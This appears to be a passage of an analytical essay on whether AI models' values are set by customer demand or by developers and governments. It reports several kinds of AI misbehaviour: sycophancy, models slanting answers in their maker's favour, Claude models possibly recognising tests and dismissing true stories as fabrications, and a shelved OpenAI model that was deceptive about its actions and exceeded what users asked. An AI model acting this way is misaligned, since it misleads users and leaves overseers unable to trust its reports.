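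Sycophancy tests give another hint in the same direction. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, giving the model a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement far less in Claude Opus 4.6 than in GPT-4o Mini. But GPT-4o Mini is older and much smaller, so the gap may have nothing to do with who pays for the models. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by adding each company's revenue mix to Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophancy scores and comparing models of similar age and size.

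A comparison within one company would remove more of the other differences. The consumer share of OpenAI's revenue fell from 60% to less than half in about eight months, so researchers could put the same questions to its models from before and after the change. If the source of revenue matters, the later models should be more reserved, though the effect might be delayed because a model takes months to develop.

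Comparing Microsoft's Copilot with ChatGPT would be a cleaner test. Copilot has run largely on OpenAI's models, but more people have it through an employer or school than pay for it themselves. If the two products answered political questions differently while running on the same model, the difference would have to come from what each company added for its own customers or from its own principles, not from training text.

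## Values set by developers and states apart from demand

Customers can only reward answers that a developer has let its model give. Developers choose the graders and the example answers, and they can rewrite a system prompt overnight. In *Value Drifts*, the example answers largely set the models' values. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites research by Buyl and colleagues in which models' politics partly matched their makers'. In the strongest version of this view, demand affects an assistant's manner, but its values come from the supply side.

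If so, models should behave as their developers say they want them to, even where customers reward something else.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes its instructions in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it (OpenAI, 2025).

| Subject | Instruction to the model | Who can override it |
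|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Don't change a stance just to agree with the user | Users and business customers, if they ask explicitly |
| Contested moral and political questions | Describe the main views without taking a side | Users and business customers, if they ask explicitly |
| Revenue | Don't pursue sales for OpenAI | Nobody |
| Emotional reliance | Don't form a relationship that weakens the user's wish for human company | Nobody |

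In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough.

Political neutrality is only a default, which businesses can override. In one example, a business tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and the model does so without telling the end user why. OpenAI is stricter about its own product, promising in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose.

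Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Finke and Casper quote a passage in which Anthropic says it wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage people to rely on it more than is good for them.

Both companies therefore ask their models for less agreement than raters and users have often rewarded. But PRISM participants asked for truthfulness most often, so the documents may match what customers say they want.

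### How a document becomes behaviour

In its account of the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that its models learn from ideal answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it then rewards answers for being correct, following its Model Spec and pleasing users, among other things. A single score therefore trades off OpenAI's principles against user demand. The released update was sycophantic even though the Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

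When an AI grader scores a model's responses by applying the developer's principles, as in Anthropic's training of Claude 2, customers have no say in that part of the score.

OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training lags behind changes to the text, covers only some situations and sometimes teaches the wrong behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models comply. OpenAI says that its newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules.

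OpenAI's Model Spec calls for balance on politics, but GPT-5.5 often gave only left-leaning arguments. Most customers' stated preference doesn't explain this either.

### The companies' own tests of political bias

Both companies published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. OpenAI's test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI model graded the answers for five faults, such as stating personal opinions or covering only one side. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

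OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of all answers were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI acknowledges that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own politics. The article argues that OpenAI was mostly trying to reduce sycophancy, by making ChatGPT less likely to act like someone with strong opinions. OpenAI was therefore training against a preference its raters had shown, which is good evidence of a supply-side cause. It is not conclusive, because Americans surveyed by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated neutral answers higher, and OpenAI may have expected neutrality to please customers overall.

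Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness using pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as requests to defend each party's approach to healthcare. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. Anthropic had an interest in the result, though two rivals scored higher than its own model.

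Anthropic's test measures whether a model serves both sides equally well when they ask for help, not which side it favours when nobody has asked it to take one. A model could pass this test and still lean left in the Washington Post's, as a later version of Claude did.

### Rules that bind every seller

Unlike the US government's purchasing rules, China's rules apply to every company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public. Since August 2023, these companies have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that could subvert state power or harm national unity. Under a supporting technical standard, companies test their models on questions the models should refuse, and the refusal rate should be at least 95%. The standard also caps refusals of acceptable questions at 5%, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse everything.

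Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton measured the likely effect by asking Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. Censored training text could explain some of this, since much Chinese writing online has already been censored. But the Chinese models also held back more when the questions were in English, so training text is less likely to explain the whole difference.

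Foreign customers of a Chinese model did not ask for its silence on subjects the Chinese government restricts. OpenAI, which doesn't have to follow those restrictions, uses a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre as an example in its Model Spec and counts changing the subject as a violation. Yet Americans rated DeepSeek's answers on American politics as close to neutral. Economic models of supply-side slant predict this pattern, with slant on the subjects the government cares about and the same slant for every user.

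### A slant in the maker's favour

Finke and Casper looked for a bias that would benefit only AI companies. They collected 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of seven companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss the stories. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether a story was correct or what it implied about the company's chief executive. AI judges that were not told which model had written each answer rated how favourable its language, content and completeness were to the company on a scale from 1 to 5.

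Comparing average ratings would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper allowed for both. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, xAI's models rate 0.50 on stories about xAI and 0.45 on stories about other companies, while other companies' models rate 0.40 and 0.50 on the same two sets. (These numbers are invented.) The partiality of xAI's models is then

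(0.50 − 0.45) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.15

The actual estimates were as follows.

| Company | Partiality toward itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

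On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's figure amounts to about 0.6 points and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A user who read one answer would not notice a difference as small as OpenAI's. Some individual answers were more striking, such as when Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a story about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem by advising the user to keep the subscription.

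Demand is a poor explanation for this slant. Google's and Meta's customers might also enjoy hearing that their assistant's maker did nothing wrong, yet those companies' models showed no partiality. State rules don't explain it either, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both answer to the Chinese government but only DeepSeek's models favoured their maker.

The results don't show that any company wanted the slant. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident (for example, by training on its employees' writing), or a model might develop that goal on its own. Only deliberate training would fully count as a supply-side cause.

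In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be careful that its own actions don't cause the company legal or reputational harm, but also not to favor the company's interests when deciding how to help users. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users toward any agenda of their own. Finke and Casper found no public statements from Google or Alibaba about such conflicts of interest, yet those companies' models were impartial, so the presence of a written principle did not predict which models would behave well.

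One weakness of the study is its small number of stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. It may also overstate Claude's partiality, because in at least 23 answers two Claude models treated a story newer than their training data as a possible test or fabrication, which could have led them to dismiss true reports. For each of the four partial companies, the newest model tested was the least partial. Companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

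### When principles follow customers

A rule that a developer writes and enforces may still have begun with customers. OpenAI says public feedback and new products often lead to changes in its Model Spec, and product staff are among those who comment on drafts. OpenAI publishes each version, but in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* it stopped promising a post about every change, so outsiders have to compare the versions themselves.

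The rule on sexual content is the clearest case of customers influencing the text. In May 2024 OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content for adults. In February 2025 it published a revised Spec, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* describes as less cautious on sensitive topics generally. By October OpenAI was exploring how to allow erotica, and it noted that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode".

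The idea of an adult mode was already public in February, so it did not originate with OpenAI's "Code Orange" over competition that October. Almost a year later, customers still did not have what they wanted. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the project had no launch date after repeated delays, and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI had made the feature depend on keeping minors out, which may have proved difficult.

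Other changes went against the most obvious commercial interest. In December 2025, the month of Altman's "code red", OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users aged 13 to 17. These protections may reduce use, but they also reduce legal risk.

The October section on forbidden objectives mentioned revenue but not time spent in the product. OpenAI then set a target for more daily users and started selling advertisements. By March 2026 it was describing the section as a commitment not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A company that wrote down only what was profitable would not have added the promise about time, unless it hoped to calm users worried about ads. The promise is also easy to keep, because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial and can still aim for more frequent visits.

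### What keeping a principle costs

A principle that always agrees with profit cannot be told apart from a sales policy. The two come apart when keeping the principle loses money. Let c be the profit a company gives up by keeping a principle, g the value of the goodwill it earns, and v what the company would pay to keep the principle for its own sake. It keeps the principle if

v + g > c

If keeping a rule costs $50 million and earns $30 million in goodwill, a company that keeps it must value the rule itself at more than $20 million. If the goodwill is worth $60 million, keeping the rule is not evidence of the company's principles. Outsiders rarely know these amounts, but they can often tell whether the cost was large.

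OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks expensive. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it was expected to be much better at working without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked.

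The decision to block the launch, made partly because of deception, also fits a commitment OpenAI made seventeen months earlier. After the GPT-4o episode, the company committed to treating problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when tests on users looked good.

Customers would probably also have disliked the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. A business would soon notice if its assistant falsely reported sending an invoice. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. Shelving the model may have cost OpenAI little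 revenue, perhaps less than releasing it would have. A harder test of whether OpenAI sets values apart from demand would be a model that users loved but OpenAI withheld for flattering them.

OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The company paused some internal work as well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which said its safeguards were good enough to proceed without slowing down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so investors' opinions could have influenced either decision. The model came out in September, which limited the commercial harm from the delay. A model's hacking ability is also separate from the values its answers express.

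In August 2025, OpenAI gave in to demand and brought back GPT-4o for paying customers, although its Model Spec opposed flattery. By the cost test, OpenAI valued keeping those customers satisfied more than its rule against flattery.

OpenAI could answer that it was following a different principle. The Spec's first general principle is to maximise users' freedom, which is consistent with letting adults choose a model they like. A company with several principles can usually find one that supports the profitable choice. The cost test therefore works best on rules that a company has ranked in advance, such as those that nobody can override, and the rule against flattery was not one of these.

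Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms passes the test more clearly, because the company lost a contract and the government's goodwill. But the contract was worth only a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about what Claude says.

However, a reputation for principle can also attract customers. Claude's downloads rose sharply after the dispute, and a company that expects such a reward may accept a large loss now for a larger gain later. OpenAI itself connects its models' behavior to its reputation, since one of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. No single sacrifice can rule out this motive, because any sacrifice that can be cited as evidence is public and could therefore improve the company's reputation.

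A company that cared only about its reputation would keep its principles where people were watching and neglect them elsewhere, so behaviour that the public can't see is more informative. Finke and Casper found that models from several companies that promise fairness showed a partiality that is nearly invisible in ordinary use. The companies may not have known about it, so this could be simple neglect. The newest models were already less partial before the study came out, so bad publicity from it cannot explain that improvement. Researchers could repeat the test with fresh news stories and also test for hidden slants that nobody has publicised. If the companies fix only the publicised slant, concern for reputation will be the better explanation.
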